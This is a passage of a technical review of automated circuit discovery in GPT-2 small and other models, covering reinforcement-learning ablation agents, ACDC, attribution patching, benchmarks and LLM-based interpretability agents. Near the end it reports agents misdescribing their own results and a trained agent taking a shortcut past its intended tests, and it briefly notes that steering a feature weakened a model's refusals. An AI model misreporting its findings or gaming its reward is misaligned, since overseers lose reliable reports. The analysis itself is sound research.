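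Here the control term explains very little. Wang fed GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. Random tokens can't be predicted the first time, so any success on the second copy has to come from copying. With the model intact, the loss was 12.61 on the first copy and 0.21 on the second. Ablating the five induction heads raised the loss on the second copy to 7.65, which removed 60.8% of the benefit of seeing the tokens before. The loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.09. Ablating all five had so little effect on ordinary text that the penalty for ablating one of them can hardly have kept it off the list.

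Redundancy fits the numbers better. The five heads belong to the same community of 30. Ablating only the other 25 removed 72.9% of the benefit, and ablating all 30 removed 94.7%. The separate effects of ablating the five and the other 25 add up to far more than 94.7%, so the two groups must overlap in what they contribute. Ablating random sets of 30 heads from the same layers typically removed about 2%.

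Yet heads in this community can look unimportant when ablated alone. By Wang's measure, head 4.11, a Previous Token head in the IOI circuit, has the strongest connection to the keys of each of the induction heads, but ablating it alone removed only 1.9% of the benefit. If some of the agent's other picks came from this community, they would count as misses in a comparison with the five induction heads even though they help with the behaviour. The score of two out of five is therefore harsh on the agent, as well as a sign that its reward misses things.

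A smaller experiment shows that ablating one head at a time can miss heads capable of doing the task. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model with eight heads in its second layer to label images from examples in its input. All eight became induction heads to some degree. Ablating the strongest lowered accuracy by a percentage point or two, and ablating any other made almost no difference. When the researchers switched off all but one head in the second layer, several of the heads did the task well alone. The strongest reached 98% accuracy by itself, and the other seven together reached about the same. An agent rewarded for lost accuracy in this model would find only the strongest head and dismiss the other seven. The problem should be milder in MechRL, because Khadka's logit difference is more sensitive than accuracy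 and can fall well before the answer changes.

The five heads also got onto the hand-made list because of where they attend. Wang ranked heads by how much attention they pay to the token after the earlier occurrence, so a head can rank high even if the output depends little on it. Comparing the agent's choices with the exhaustive search's top ten is a better way to separate the agent's mistakes from flaws in the reward. Head 6.9 shows that this comparison and the one with the hand-made list can give different answers.

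### The transfer test

Khadka then tried the policy on a behaviour it had not trained on, in which the model completes the documentation of a Python function. For example, the function might take the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last". Its documentation lists them one per line, each after the word "param". Once the model has seen the lines for "load" and "size", it should predict "files" after the next "param".

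With no further training, the agent scored 1.467, about 9% of the way from a random picker's score (1.395) to the best single head's (2.175). When Khadka also let the agent test five candidate heads at each step and keep the best, its score rose to 2.103, or 91% of the way, which looks like successful transfer.

But the random picker doesn't appear to have had the same help. How well would it have done with five tests per step?

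Suppose it never picks the same head twice and puts the four losing candidates back in the pool. After t steps, 144 − t heads are left, and five random candidates all miss the best head with probability (139 − t)/(144 − t). Multiplying this over 50 steps, most of the factors cancel:

chance of finding the best head = 1 − (94 × 93 × 92 × 91 × 90)/(144 × 143 × 142 × 141 × 140) ≈ 0.89

So random picking would find the best head in about 89% of episodes, up from 35% with one test per step.

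The published scores allow a rough estimate of the average reward from testing five candidates. If the random picker scores 2.175 in the 35% of episodes where it finds the best head, its average of 1.395 implies about 0.98 in the others. Finding the best head in 89% of episodes would raise the average to 0.89 × 2.175 + 0.11 × 0.98, or about 2.04. The true figure could be a little higher, because testing five candidates also raises the score in episodes where none of them is the best head.

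| Method | Tests per step | Forward passes | Docstring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picker | 1 | 100 | 1.395 |
| Agent | 1 | 100 | 1.467 |
| Random picker (estimate) | 5 | 500 | about 2.04 |
| Agent | 5 | 500 | 2.103 |
| Every head once | – | 288 | 2.175 |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra tests. The agent may still do slightly better than random picking, by about 0.07 with one test and 0.06 with five, but the five-test figure depends on an estimate.

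The five-test version also uses more tests than the exhaustive search it is meant to match. It runs 250, whereas testing every head in the model once takes 144. A picker that simply recorded which heads it had tested would cover all of them in 29 steps and be certain to find the best.

### Choosing the label

Docstring completion has no label, so the policy has to use one meant for another task. It scored 2.178 with the induction label, effectively the ceiling, and 1.057 with the IOI label, well below the random picker. Khadka's headline figure for docstring completion, 2.195, is close to the induction-label score, so it seems to include the benefit of choosing a good label.

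Earlier work on a different model makes the reason for the difference fairly clear. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, traced how a small model without MLP layers completes this kind of documentation. They found that induction is one stage of the behaviour. At the last "param", an induction head finds the previous "param" and picks up the argument that followed it, here "size". Two later heads use this to find "size" in the function's first line and copy the argument that comes next, "files".

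In the same study, Heimersheim and Janiak considered a strategy closer to IOI, in which the model would suppress argument names that have already occurred twice. They were quite certain that the model matches arguments as described above and, to some extent, counts lines, but they did not claim this certainty about suppression. Their circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance, and GPT-2 small may do the task with other kinds of heads. Still, it would be surprising if an agent that had learned to find induction heads did badly here.

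That makes docstring completion a weak test of transfer. The policy may have learned something general about searching, or it may have tried the heads it had memorised for induction and found that one of them also matters for docstrings. A simple baseline could distinguish between these explanations by testing the ten best heads from the exhaustive induction search on docstring prompts, which takes 20 forward passes. If the best docstring head is among those ten, the result can be explained without a learned search.

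The IOI result points towards memorised lists. Its score of 1.057 is close to the 0.98 estimated for episodes in which the random picker misses the best head, so the agent must have missed that head most of the time with this label. A policy that responded to its rewards should have switched to other heads when its usual IOI heads did poorly, whatever the label was.

### What a harder version would need

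Khadka acknowledges that the agent ablates only single heads. This is the paper's most serious limit, because an agent could help with searching combinations of heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing every pair takes about 20,600 passes, and testing every set of three takes nearly a million. To search combinations with less computation, a policy would have to learn in episodes where ablations accumulate, so that the reward for ablating one head depends on which others are already off. The first version did not train the policy this way.

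Khadka also lists the use of only one small model as a limit, and redundancy could make larger models harder. Wang found that ablating the five strongest induction heads together removed only 4.7% of the benefit of copying in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. Ablating a community of 47 heads in GPT-2 medium removed 93.4%. An agent that ablates one head at a time would therefore find almost no reward for induction in these models, however well it searched, unless some other head matters more by itself.

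The paper also has only one held-out task, which closely resembles one of the two training tasks. A more demanding test would use a behaviour whose best heads are useless for both training tasks. Checking for this in advance by exhaustive search takes only 288 passes per candidate behaviour.

The agent receives a task code instead of a description of the behaviour. Replacing the code with a sentence such as "the model copies repeated text" would be easy, but with only two training tasks, the policy could treat the two sentences as arbitrary labels. To learn how the words relate to the heads, it would need to train on many behaviours with many descriptions.

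## Training one agent to prune connections for many behaviours

In June 2026 Khadka revised MechRL and replaced the agent that ablated single heads. The new agent starts with a large set of GPT-2 small's connections, cuts some of them in steps and returns the rest. The effect of each cut depends on what the agent has already removed. The same policy handles every behaviour, whereas competing programs run a new search for each one.

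### Testing each connection

ACDC, the program that Conmy and colleagues introduced, needs a set of prompts, a corrupted partner for each prompt, and a threshold. It works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a connection into the current component and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
2. Run the model and measure the KL divergence between its output and the intact model's.
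3. If the cut raised the divergence by less than the threshold, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the connection.
4. After testing every connection into this component, move to the next component back.

ACDC handles backups better than a ranking by single ablations because its cuts accumulate. Suppose heads A and B can each supply the right name, and the threshold is 0.01. Cutting A's connection to the output raises the divergence by only 0.002, so ACDC cuts it. B is now the only source of the name, and cutting it would raise the divergence by 0.5, so ACDC keeps B. The resulting circuit works but leaves out A. If ACDC had tested B first, it would have cut B and kept A. Conmy and colleagues found one task where the order of testing changed the result.

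The threshold limits the damage from each cut but not the total. A thousand cuts that each add 0.0009 would all pass a threshold of 0.001, yet together they would raise the divergence by 0.9. Users therefore usually try several thresholds and check the finished circuits.

On the "greater-than" task, where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the circuit that people had found by hand. But on the IOI task, ACDC missed the Negative Name Movers when it used logit difference as its metric, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds.

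### Estimating every effect at once

ACDC needs a forward pass for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the tests with an estimate, a method they called edge attribution patching (EAP). For each connection,

estimated effect = (value on the corrupted prompt − value on the normal prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the connection's value changes. EAP gets the values from two forward passes and all the gradients from one backward pass. It then keeps the k connections whose estimates have the largest absolute value.

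The estimate is exact only if the metric changes at a constant rate. In a small model that completes docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates were only loosely related to the measured effects (R² = 0.27). But to find a circuit, a method only has to rank the right connections near the top. EAP matched the circuits researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

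EAP estimates effects poorly where the metric is flat. Suppose a connection carries the value 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The metric rises from 0 to 1 as the value goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for higher values. Patching the connection would lower the metric by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. This version is called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), and they used five blends. If the connection's value changes in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and EAP-IG estimates a fall of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. That is still too low, but it is no longer zero.

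On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which is necessary for the behaviour. On IOI, however, EAP-IG's circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from measured effects quickly passed 0.8.

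### Searches that learn which parts to keep

Other searches use gradient descent to learn which parts to keep, as Li, Davies and Nadeau did for toxic text. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applies this approach to connections. On IOI with several sentence templates, the method found circuits with 2.65 times fewer connections than the next-best method at the same faithfulness. It also ran on a 13-billion-parameter model. By July 2026, *CircuitKIT* alone included thirteen search algorithms.

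*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing such methods. It measures the faithfulness of a method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and summarises the resulting curve with two scores. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, its CMD is 0.5, but its CPR is 1.0, the same as if faithfulness were 1 at every size.

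Attribution and learned masks did best in the original comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a contest on the benchmark later that year, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well.

The MAttr method from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) then took first place on the leaderboard, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. MAttr learns a score for each part of the model. At every training step it picks a random circuit size, patches the parts that score too low to be in a circuit of that size, and adjusts the scores to preserve the behaviour, so one run gives circuits of every size.

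The leaderboard uses CPR, and circuits that matched the full model at every size would score 1. MAttr's score of 5.6 means its circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer more than fivefold on average. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) used CMD to compare MAttr with their own method, JuntaLearner, in *Slaying the Hydra*. They summed 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task, so a perfect total would be 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr scored 1.0.

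JuntaLearner also handles backups better. It patches sets of heads at once and learns which heads belong to the sets that do the most damage. It starts with large sets, which are likely to include both a head and its backup, then shrinks them to separate the important heads from the rest. On all three models tested, this worked better than training on single heads throughout.

Both of these 2026 methods appeared after Khadka's revision, which compares the agent with ACDC and EAP-IG.

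### What the agent sees and does

Before the agent acts, EAP-IG scores all of GPT-2 small's connections and gives the agent the top 3,000. At each step the agent can cut a batch of 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, cut out a whole component, or stop. A search lasts at most 150 steps, so the agent needs the large cuts. On the greater-than task it ends up with 464 connections, and getting there from 3,000 would take 85 batches even at 30 connections each.

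The agent receives sixteen numbers about each connection, including its EAP-IG score, its rank, and the layers and types of the components at either end. It also receives the number of connections remaining, the current circuit's faithfulness, and how much the last cut changed that faithfulness. Because the numbers don't identify which head a connection belongs to, the agent can't memorise a list of heads for each task, as the head-level agent could.

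The agent doesn't receive a label or description of the behaviour. Its only information about the target comes from the attribution scores and from the changes in faithfulness as it cuts connections. The same policy can therefore run on a new behaviour without anyone choosing a label for it, but a person still has to turn the description into pairs of prompts.

Faithfulness here is

f = 1 − KL/KL_cut

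KL is the divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's, and KL_cut is the divergence when all the connections are cut. If KL_cut is 2.0 and a circuit's KL is 0.1, then f = 0.95. Exaggerating the right answer can raise CPR above 1, but it can't raise f above 1 because it increases the divergence.

### A reward for small circuits

After each step, Khadka computes a score for the current circuit:

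score = w(1 − k/K) − λ × max(0, τ − f)

Here k is the number of connections left out of K = 3,000, and τ is the target faithfulness. The weights are w = 1 and λ = 5. The reward is the change in score since the previous step. If the target is 0.95 and the agent keeps 1,000 connections with a faithfulness of 0.96, the score is 0.667.

| Next cut | Connections left | Faithfulness | New score | Reward |
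|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 connections that hardly matter | 970 | 0.955 | 0.677 | +0.010 |
| 30 connections, a few of them useful | 970 | 0.940 | 0.627 | −0.040 |
| 1 vital connection | 999 | 0.800 | −0.083 | −0.750 |

Losing faithfulness lowers the score only below the target, where each percentage point lost cancels out the gain from removing 150 connections. Khadka sets each behaviour's target to the faithfulness of its full candidate set, so any loss is penalised unless other cuts make up for it. Each reward is a change in score, so the rewards in a search add up to the final score minus the starting one, apart from a small discount for later steps. The agent therefore gains nothing by taking a roundabout route to the same circuit.

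This reward has no term for side effects. In the first version of MechRL, the reward subtracted damage to the model's performance on ordinary text, but in the revised version the agent is rewarded for finding a small sufficient circuit, which is tested only on the target prompts. A connection that every behaviour needs, such as the one from the input to the first MLP layer, counts as much as one that only the target behaviour needs. An agent could therefore earn a high reward for a circuit made largely of general-purpose parts, and ablating that circuit would damage many other behaviours.

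Khadka ablated the finished circuits and found that the target behaviour collapsed, which suggests the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. In a second check, labelled "specificity", random circuits of the same size were unfaithful. This rules out size as the explanation for the agent's results, but the check doesn't test any other behaviour.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues have a measure that would fill the gap:

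net = min(1, damage to the target) − average damage to the other tasks

A damage of 1 equals the damage from patching every candidate part, and an improvement on another task counts as zero. If ablating a circuit does 0.9 damage to its target and 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4 to four other tasks, the average damage to the other tasks is 0.2, and subtracting it from 0.9 gives a net score of 0.7.

Their results suggest that the omission matters. MAttr, like Khadka's agent, learns to find sufficient circuits. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, it nearly equalled JuntaLearner on faithfulness (0.58 against 0.59), but its net score was only 0.36, against 0.48, and was slightly negative on its worst combination. These figures are averages over many circuit sizes, weighted towards small circuits. JuntaLearner was trained without any penalty for side effects. It apparently did better because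 it learned from ablating the circuit instead of everything around it. But patching heads one at a time and ranking them by the measured damage gave a net score of 0.47, almost the same as JuntaLearner's.

An agent's reward could include the net score. Computing it would require one extra forward pass on the target and one on each control task, and scoring only the final circuit would limit the added compute.

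### Twelve training tasks, three behaviours

Khadka trained the policy on four versions each of IOI, docstring completion and the greater-than task, for twelve tasks in total. In one version of greater-than, a war "lasted from" one year to another, and in a second it "took place between" them. Rai, Geva and Yao found that different wordings can require partly different circuits, so the versions add some variety. But the policy trained on only three behaviours, with twenty pairs of prompts for each.

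Khadka tested the policy on seven other behaviours: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, subject-verb agreement, completing acronyms, two kinds of syllogism, matching countries with capitals, and multiple-choice questions. For each one, Khadka ran the frozen policy, then trained it on that behaviour for another 80 rounds and ran it again.

The extra training improved faithfulness wherever there was room to improve, and usually changed the circuit's size only modestly. On the simple syllogism, however, the circuit shrank from 1,175 connections to 290, while its faithfulness rose from 0.826 to 0.92. Afterwards, the seven circuits had between 290 and 700 connections and a faithfulness of 0.89 to 0.99.

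To test whether the earlier training had helped, Khadka also trained new policies from scratch on each of the seven behaviours, with the same reward and candidate connections but 200 rounds instead of 80. On six behaviours, the new policies' circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times larger and no more faithful. On the seventh, the circuit was no smaller and was less faithful.

This is good evidence that something carried over, since the policies differed only in where they started. It could be a simple rule, such as cutting low-scored connections in batches of 30 and slowing down as faithfulness approaches the target. A policy that had learned that rule would have a large head start over one that begins by acting at random. Someone could write the rule by hand in a few lines and run it on the same behaviours. If it matched the trained policy, there would be little need for the 1,200 rounds of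 training.

### What the prefilter has already decided

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and EAP-IG removes 29,491 of them before the agent starts. On IOI the agent finishes with 1,123, so EAP-IG made 94% of the cuts. The agent can't restore connections that EAP-IG wrongly discards. These are likely to include the connections of dormant backup components, because EAP-IG doesn't switch off one component to see what another does.

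Khadka checked whether the agent does more than follow EAP-IG's ranking. On nine of ten behaviours, the agent's circuits were at least as faithful as circuits built from the same number of top-ranked connections. After extra training, the agent was also ahead on the tenth, subject-verb agreement. Its advantage was largest where the behaviour was spread over many connections. However, the comparison favoured the agent, which ran the model about 2,500 times to check its cuts, while the ranking was used without such checks.

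Between 30% and 50% of the connections in the agent's circuits ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size built from the top-ranked connections. If the agent had chosen randomly from the candidates, that share would be 63% to 85%. Deleting the low-ranked connections lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. But deleting up to half of almost any circuit should lower its faithfulness, so the test needs a comparison with deleting the same number of top-ranked connections.

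Khadka's explanation is that attribution scores correlate only weakly with true effects. Khadka credits this finding to Hanna and colleagues, but it comes from Syed and colleagues' test of the older EAP. Hanna and colleagues reported correlations above 0.8 for EAP-IG. They did find that EAP-IG ranks the full list of connections less accurately than EAP, though it agreed better with measured effects on which few dozen matter most. An agent therefore has some room to improve on the ranking below those few dozen, where it makes many of its choices.

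The prefilter is also why Khadka left out induction, one of the first version's two training tasks. A faithful induction circuit could be found only when the prefilter kept about 16,000 candidates, half the connections in the model. This fits Wang's finding that induction in GPT-2 small is spread over a community of about 30 heads. Cutting 16,000 connections to 1,000 in batches of 30 would take 500 steps, more than three times the agent's limit, and the policy would have five times as many connections to choose from.

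Khadka chose 3,000 as the smallest number of candidates that allowed a faithfulness of 0.9 on every remaining behaviour. The results therefore apply to behaviours that a small part of the model can carry out. They give little idea of what would happen with a behaviour as redundant as induction.

### Finding the components that people had named

Earlier researchers had named components for six of the seven held-out behaviours. The agent's circuits contained most or all of them, from 7 of 7 for the gendered pronoun to 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. The reward does not refer to these components, so Khadka takes the overlap as a sign that the circuits reflect the model's real mechanism.

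How much it shows depends on how many other components the circuits contain. Each attention head in GPT-2 small takes part in at least 412 of the 32,491 connections. After extra training, the circuit for the gendered pronoun has 390 connections. If a circuit contains a head whenever it keeps one of the head's connections, then 390 connections drawn at random would miss a given head with a probability of about

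(1 − 412/32,491)³⁹⁰ ≈ 0.007

So a random circuit of this size would contain nearly every head in the model. The agent's circuits may concentrate on far fewer heads, which would make 7 out of 7 impressive. To show that, Khadka would need to report the share of each circuit's components that earlier researchers had also named.

### Size and cost against a fresh search

Khadka ran ACDC and EAP-IG on the same ten behaviours, aiming for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. EAP-IG's circuits came from a greedy search through its scores. The table gives the number of connections in each circuit, with faithfulness in brackets. The policy trained on only the first three behaviours.

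| Behaviour | ACDC | ACDC's forward passes | EAP-IG | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 11,918 | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-than | 84 (0.94) | 4,383 | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 19,940 | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (0.94) | 4,155 | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 (0.91) | 6,590 | 700 (0.92) | 440 (0.94) |
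| Acronyms | 103 (0.94) | 3,401 | 100 (0.91) | 445 (0.96) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 7,682 | 3,000 (0.90) | 290 (0.92) |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 (0.92) | 9,782 | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) |
| Country and capital | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (0.94) | 9,599 | 2,000 (0.91) | 700 (0.93) |

The agent used between 2,364 and 2,551 forward passes per behaviour (2,528 for IOI), because Khadka ran 17 searches of up to 150 steps and kept the best result. EAP-IG needs no further passes after computing its scores.

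ACDC's circuits are smaller. Leaving aside country and capital, where it never reached 0.9, the agent's circuits have 1.4 to 5.8 times as many connections. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent because its target was usually above 0.9. On IOI, its circuit is more faithful than ACDC's, and it might have removed more connections with a target of 0.9. The higher target doesn't explain the docstring result, where ACDC's circuit is both smaller and more faithful.

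EAP-IG finds smaller circuits than the agent on IOI, greater-than, the gendered pronoun and acronyms, but it needs many more connections on the other six behaviours. On the simple syllogism it uses the full 3,000 connections and still falls just short of 0.9.

The agent's advantage over ACDC is the number of passes per search. ACDC averaged 8,262 and the agent 2,475, a saving of 5,787. Training took 1,200 rounds of 512 steps, with one pass per step:

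1,200 × 512 = 614,400 passes

614,400 / 5,787 ≈ 106

So the agent would start to save computation at about the 107th behaviour. People have worked out far fewer circuits than that in GPT-2 small.

Even this is too favourable to the agent, because it counts only the frozen policy's passes but uses circuits from the version that had extra training. For the seven held-out behaviours, the table gives circuit sizes after the 80 extra rounds, which is why the simple syllogism has 290 connections rather than 1,175. Those rounds take another 80 × 512 = 40,960 passes per behaviour, which are missing from the agent's count. With them included, the agent uses about five times as many passes as ACDC does on average, and more than twice as many as the longest ACDC search, so it would never offset the passes used to train it. Khadka claims no overall saving and says that ACDC finds smaller circuits. The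 argument for the agent is that a policy can learn the procedure once and reuse it.

The table omits a method that needs less compute, which is to run EAP first and then ACDC on the connections EAP keeps. Syed and colleagues recommended this combination, which improved on EAP alone in their docstring test. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) takes a similar approach. Given the agent's 3,000 candidates, ACDC would need at most 3,000 passes per threshold, only about 525 more than the agent. If one threshold were enough, even the frozen policy would have to handle about 1,170 behaviours before the compute it saved matched the compute used to train it, and ACDC's circuits would probably still be smaller.

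Each forward pass takes more compute in a larger model, which ought to favour a policy that needs fewer passes. But searches for a single behaviour have also become faster. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on its slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head in turn. The number of passes JuntaLearner needs doesn't grow with the number of candidates. Khadka's policy has so far run only on GPT-2 small.

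### Learning from circuits that are already known

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, also trained one network for many cases, but using correct answers instead of rewards. They used small transformers trained to carry out known programs, most from an existing benchmark and eight of their own, so the true circuit was known for each. Their network receives a model's connections, with the activity and gradients on each one, and predicts which belong to the circuit without cutting any, so a new case needs no search.

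On 16 cases held back from training, the network's median AUROC was 0.946. AUROC is the chance that a connection inside the circuit gets a higher score than one outside it, and guessing would give 0.5. Preventing the network from combining information about related connections lowered the median only to 0.926. Most of its success therefore came from scoring each connection by its own features, much as attribution does.

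Tan and colleagues also adapted a method that fits a new predictor to each case without seeing the correct circuits, and its median was 0.950. As in Khadka's experiments, learning across cases avoided a new search for each case but didn't give better circuits. Khadka's reward needs only prompts and a model to run them on, while Tan and colleagues' approach needs known circuits for training. They know of no established way to prove that a circuit in an ordinary language model is the correct one.

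## Language models that run the ablations themselves

A person has to write every test in advance for Khadka's two policies, because neither can read a description. A language model with the right tools can read a description such as "the model closes a quotation with the kind of mark that opened it", write sentences containing quotations, ablate a head, and use the result to decide what to try next.

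### Hypothesis, experiment, revision

An investigation of that behaviour might go like this (the numbers are invented):

1. Hypothesis: head 4.3 carries the kind of mark forward to the end of the quotation.
2. Experiment: the agent writes 20 sentences with single marks and 20 with double marks, and ablates head 4.3.
3. Result: the logit difference between the right mark and the wrong one falls from 3.0 to 0.8.
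4. Revision: the head might handle brackets too. The agent writes sentences with brackets and repeats the ablation. The preference for the right bracket also falls, so the agent drops the idea that this head is specific to quotations and tests later heads.
5. Answer: the agent returns a list of heads, with the measurements behind it.

At step 4, a language model has the advantage over a small policy network because it can propose brackets even if nobody has put them in a control set. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind to explain circuits people had already found. It writes three to five hypotheses per round, and averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component.

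The design goes back to MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) as an agent for studying image classifiers. They gave GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, tools to fetch the 15 images that most activate a neuron, generate new images from text and edit existing ones. MAIA wrote short programs that combined these tools. Most of its experiments changed the input image, for instance by replacing a dog's bow tie, and left the network intact.

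One use of MAIA came close to ablation. A classifier trained to distinguish four dog breeds had partly learned the backgrounds, because each breed in its training pictures went with a certain background. The researchers took the 50 most informative of its 512 final neurons, and MAIA tested each one and kept 22 that seemed to respond to the dog. A classifier rebuilt on those 22 scored 83.7% on pictures that paired breeds and backgrounds differently, up from 73.1% for the original. Keeping 22 neurons at random gave 70.5%, and a standard statistical selection gave 75.7%, so MAIA's choice of neurons made a difference. Like the person who picked features in Marks and colleagues' professor-and-nurse experiment, MAIA needed no balanced data.

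Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needed people to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on a few images. They tried to limit the bias by letting MAIA get image descriptions from a new instance of GPT-4V that had no access to the earlier experiments. An agent that ablates components can make the same mistake. If it ablates only the head it suspects and the score falls by 0.5, it may report success without checking whether ablating most other heads in that layer would have the same effect.

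### Agents that search for features

MAIA usually started from a neuron that someone had chosen. *SAGE* (2025) likewise starts from a given learned feature, then tests and revises explanations of it. InterpAgent, the system described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), also searches for features. It accepts a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text" and divides the work between two agents.

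The first, FeatureFinder, runs labelled groups of prompts through a model and records how strongly each feature responds. It then uses a rank-based statistical test to find features that are more active on one group than on the rest, and discards those with small differences. A language model screens the remaining candidates. For five language families tested in Gemma-2, a series of open models, the screening kept between 0.2% and 4.0% of the candidates. For the Romance languages, it kept 18 of 2,453. The features it kept responded more to their own language family than to random text, but this is a weak test because the search had selected them for that difference.

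The second agent, FeatureExplainer, writes a hypothesis about a feature, then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures and revises it up to four times. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised hypothesis beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

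Because one original competes with four revisions, a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Gemini's revisions came first almost exactly that often, Claude's did so for 50 of 60 features, where chance would give 48, and GPT-4o mini's original came first more often than chance would predict. These win rates therefore don't show that the agent learned anything from its experiments, though choosing the best of five can still give a user a better explanation than taking the first one.

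A more informative test compares FeatureFinder with manual work. In a small model of Python code whose weights are mostly zero, earlier researchers had identified four neurons that help to close a string with the right quotation mark. FeatureFinder recovered two of them in under two minutes, compared with about a day for a researcher. Its task was easier because its prompts were already sorted into groups that included single-quoted and double-quoted strings. It missed one neuron because that neuron responds to both kinds of mark, and another because of where in the network it measured activity. The first problem would affect any search that relies on contrasts between groups, because a neuron used for both groups doesn't distinguish them, even though ablating it could break the behaviour in both.

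InterpAgent can also test whether a feature causes a behaviour, by pushing the model's activations along the feature's direction or against it. In one demonstration, pushing against a feature linked to dangerous content made Gemma-2-2B less likely to refuse a prompt on that subject. The model still answered harmless prompts normally and still refused an unrelated illicit request. This checked for side effects on only a handful of prompts, and InterpAgent did not use the check in its search.

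### Good experiments, misread results

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten agents on the same kind of search. Each agent received a description of a concept and had to pick one of 131,072 learned features in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. It could write texts and see which features they activated. The researchers scored the agents' choices for 20 concepts alongside features that experts had selected.

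| Measure | Best agent | Expert features |
|---|---|---|
| Separates texts with the concept from texts without it | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Makes the model write about the concept when amplified | 31.5 | 57.8 |

The agents did much worse on the second measure, which scored the causal effect of the features they chose. But they had no tool for amplifying a feature during the search, so they had to choose by correlation. The experts also had an advantage, because some of their features came from public steering presets and were already known to work. An agent that could run interventions might close part of the gap.

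Agents also sometimes misread results they already had, which tools wouldn't fix. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for Portuguese, it wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that scored higher on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms and chose one that scored 70.25 on a medical history without any symptoms, which it described as negligible in its report. In another case, Opus 5 correctly rejected a feature that seemed to mean "cat" because it responded even more strongly to "Copycat killer". A reward for running control experiments would not have distinguished this case from the two failures, since the agents ran controls in all three.

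### Circuit Detective

These agents all rely on prompting. Iqbal's *Can an LLM Learn to Investigate Another LLM?* describes Circuit Detective, an attempt to train one. A single developer built it for a hackathon in under 48 hours, and it succeeded only on toy models. It is still useful as a study of rewards because Iqbal published the failed runs and the measurements that revealed the failures.

The agent is Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with two billion parameters and access to four tools. One ranks attention heads by how strongly they show the pattern of an induction head, another measures the intact model's behaviour, a third zero-ablates a head and reports how far the behaviour drops, and the last submits an answer and ends the run. Five scores record whether the tool calls were valid, whether the agent inspected the ranking, whether it ablated anything, whether it had tested the submitted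 head and seen a clear drop, and whether the answer was right. Fixed rules determine all five scores, so the agent cannot raise them by fooling a judge model.

Iqbal trained a language model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several attempts at a task and makes the model more likely to repeat those that score above the group's average. The first task was to name the main induction head of a two-layer model, which was always head 1.6. Reward alone didn't work because the language model hardly ever submitted an answer, so there was almost nothing to reward. A short round of supervised training on example runs raised success to about 10%, and 200 steps of GRPO then raised it to 79%.

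The agent had learned to inspect the ranking and submit the top head, but a simple program that always submitted that head would have done better. The agent ablated anything in only 6% of runs.

| Training run | Right head submitted | Any head ablated | Any answer submitted | Right head, tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 79.2% | 6.2% | 81.2% | – |
| Small reward for untested right answers | 83.3% | 12.5% | 85.4% | 0% |
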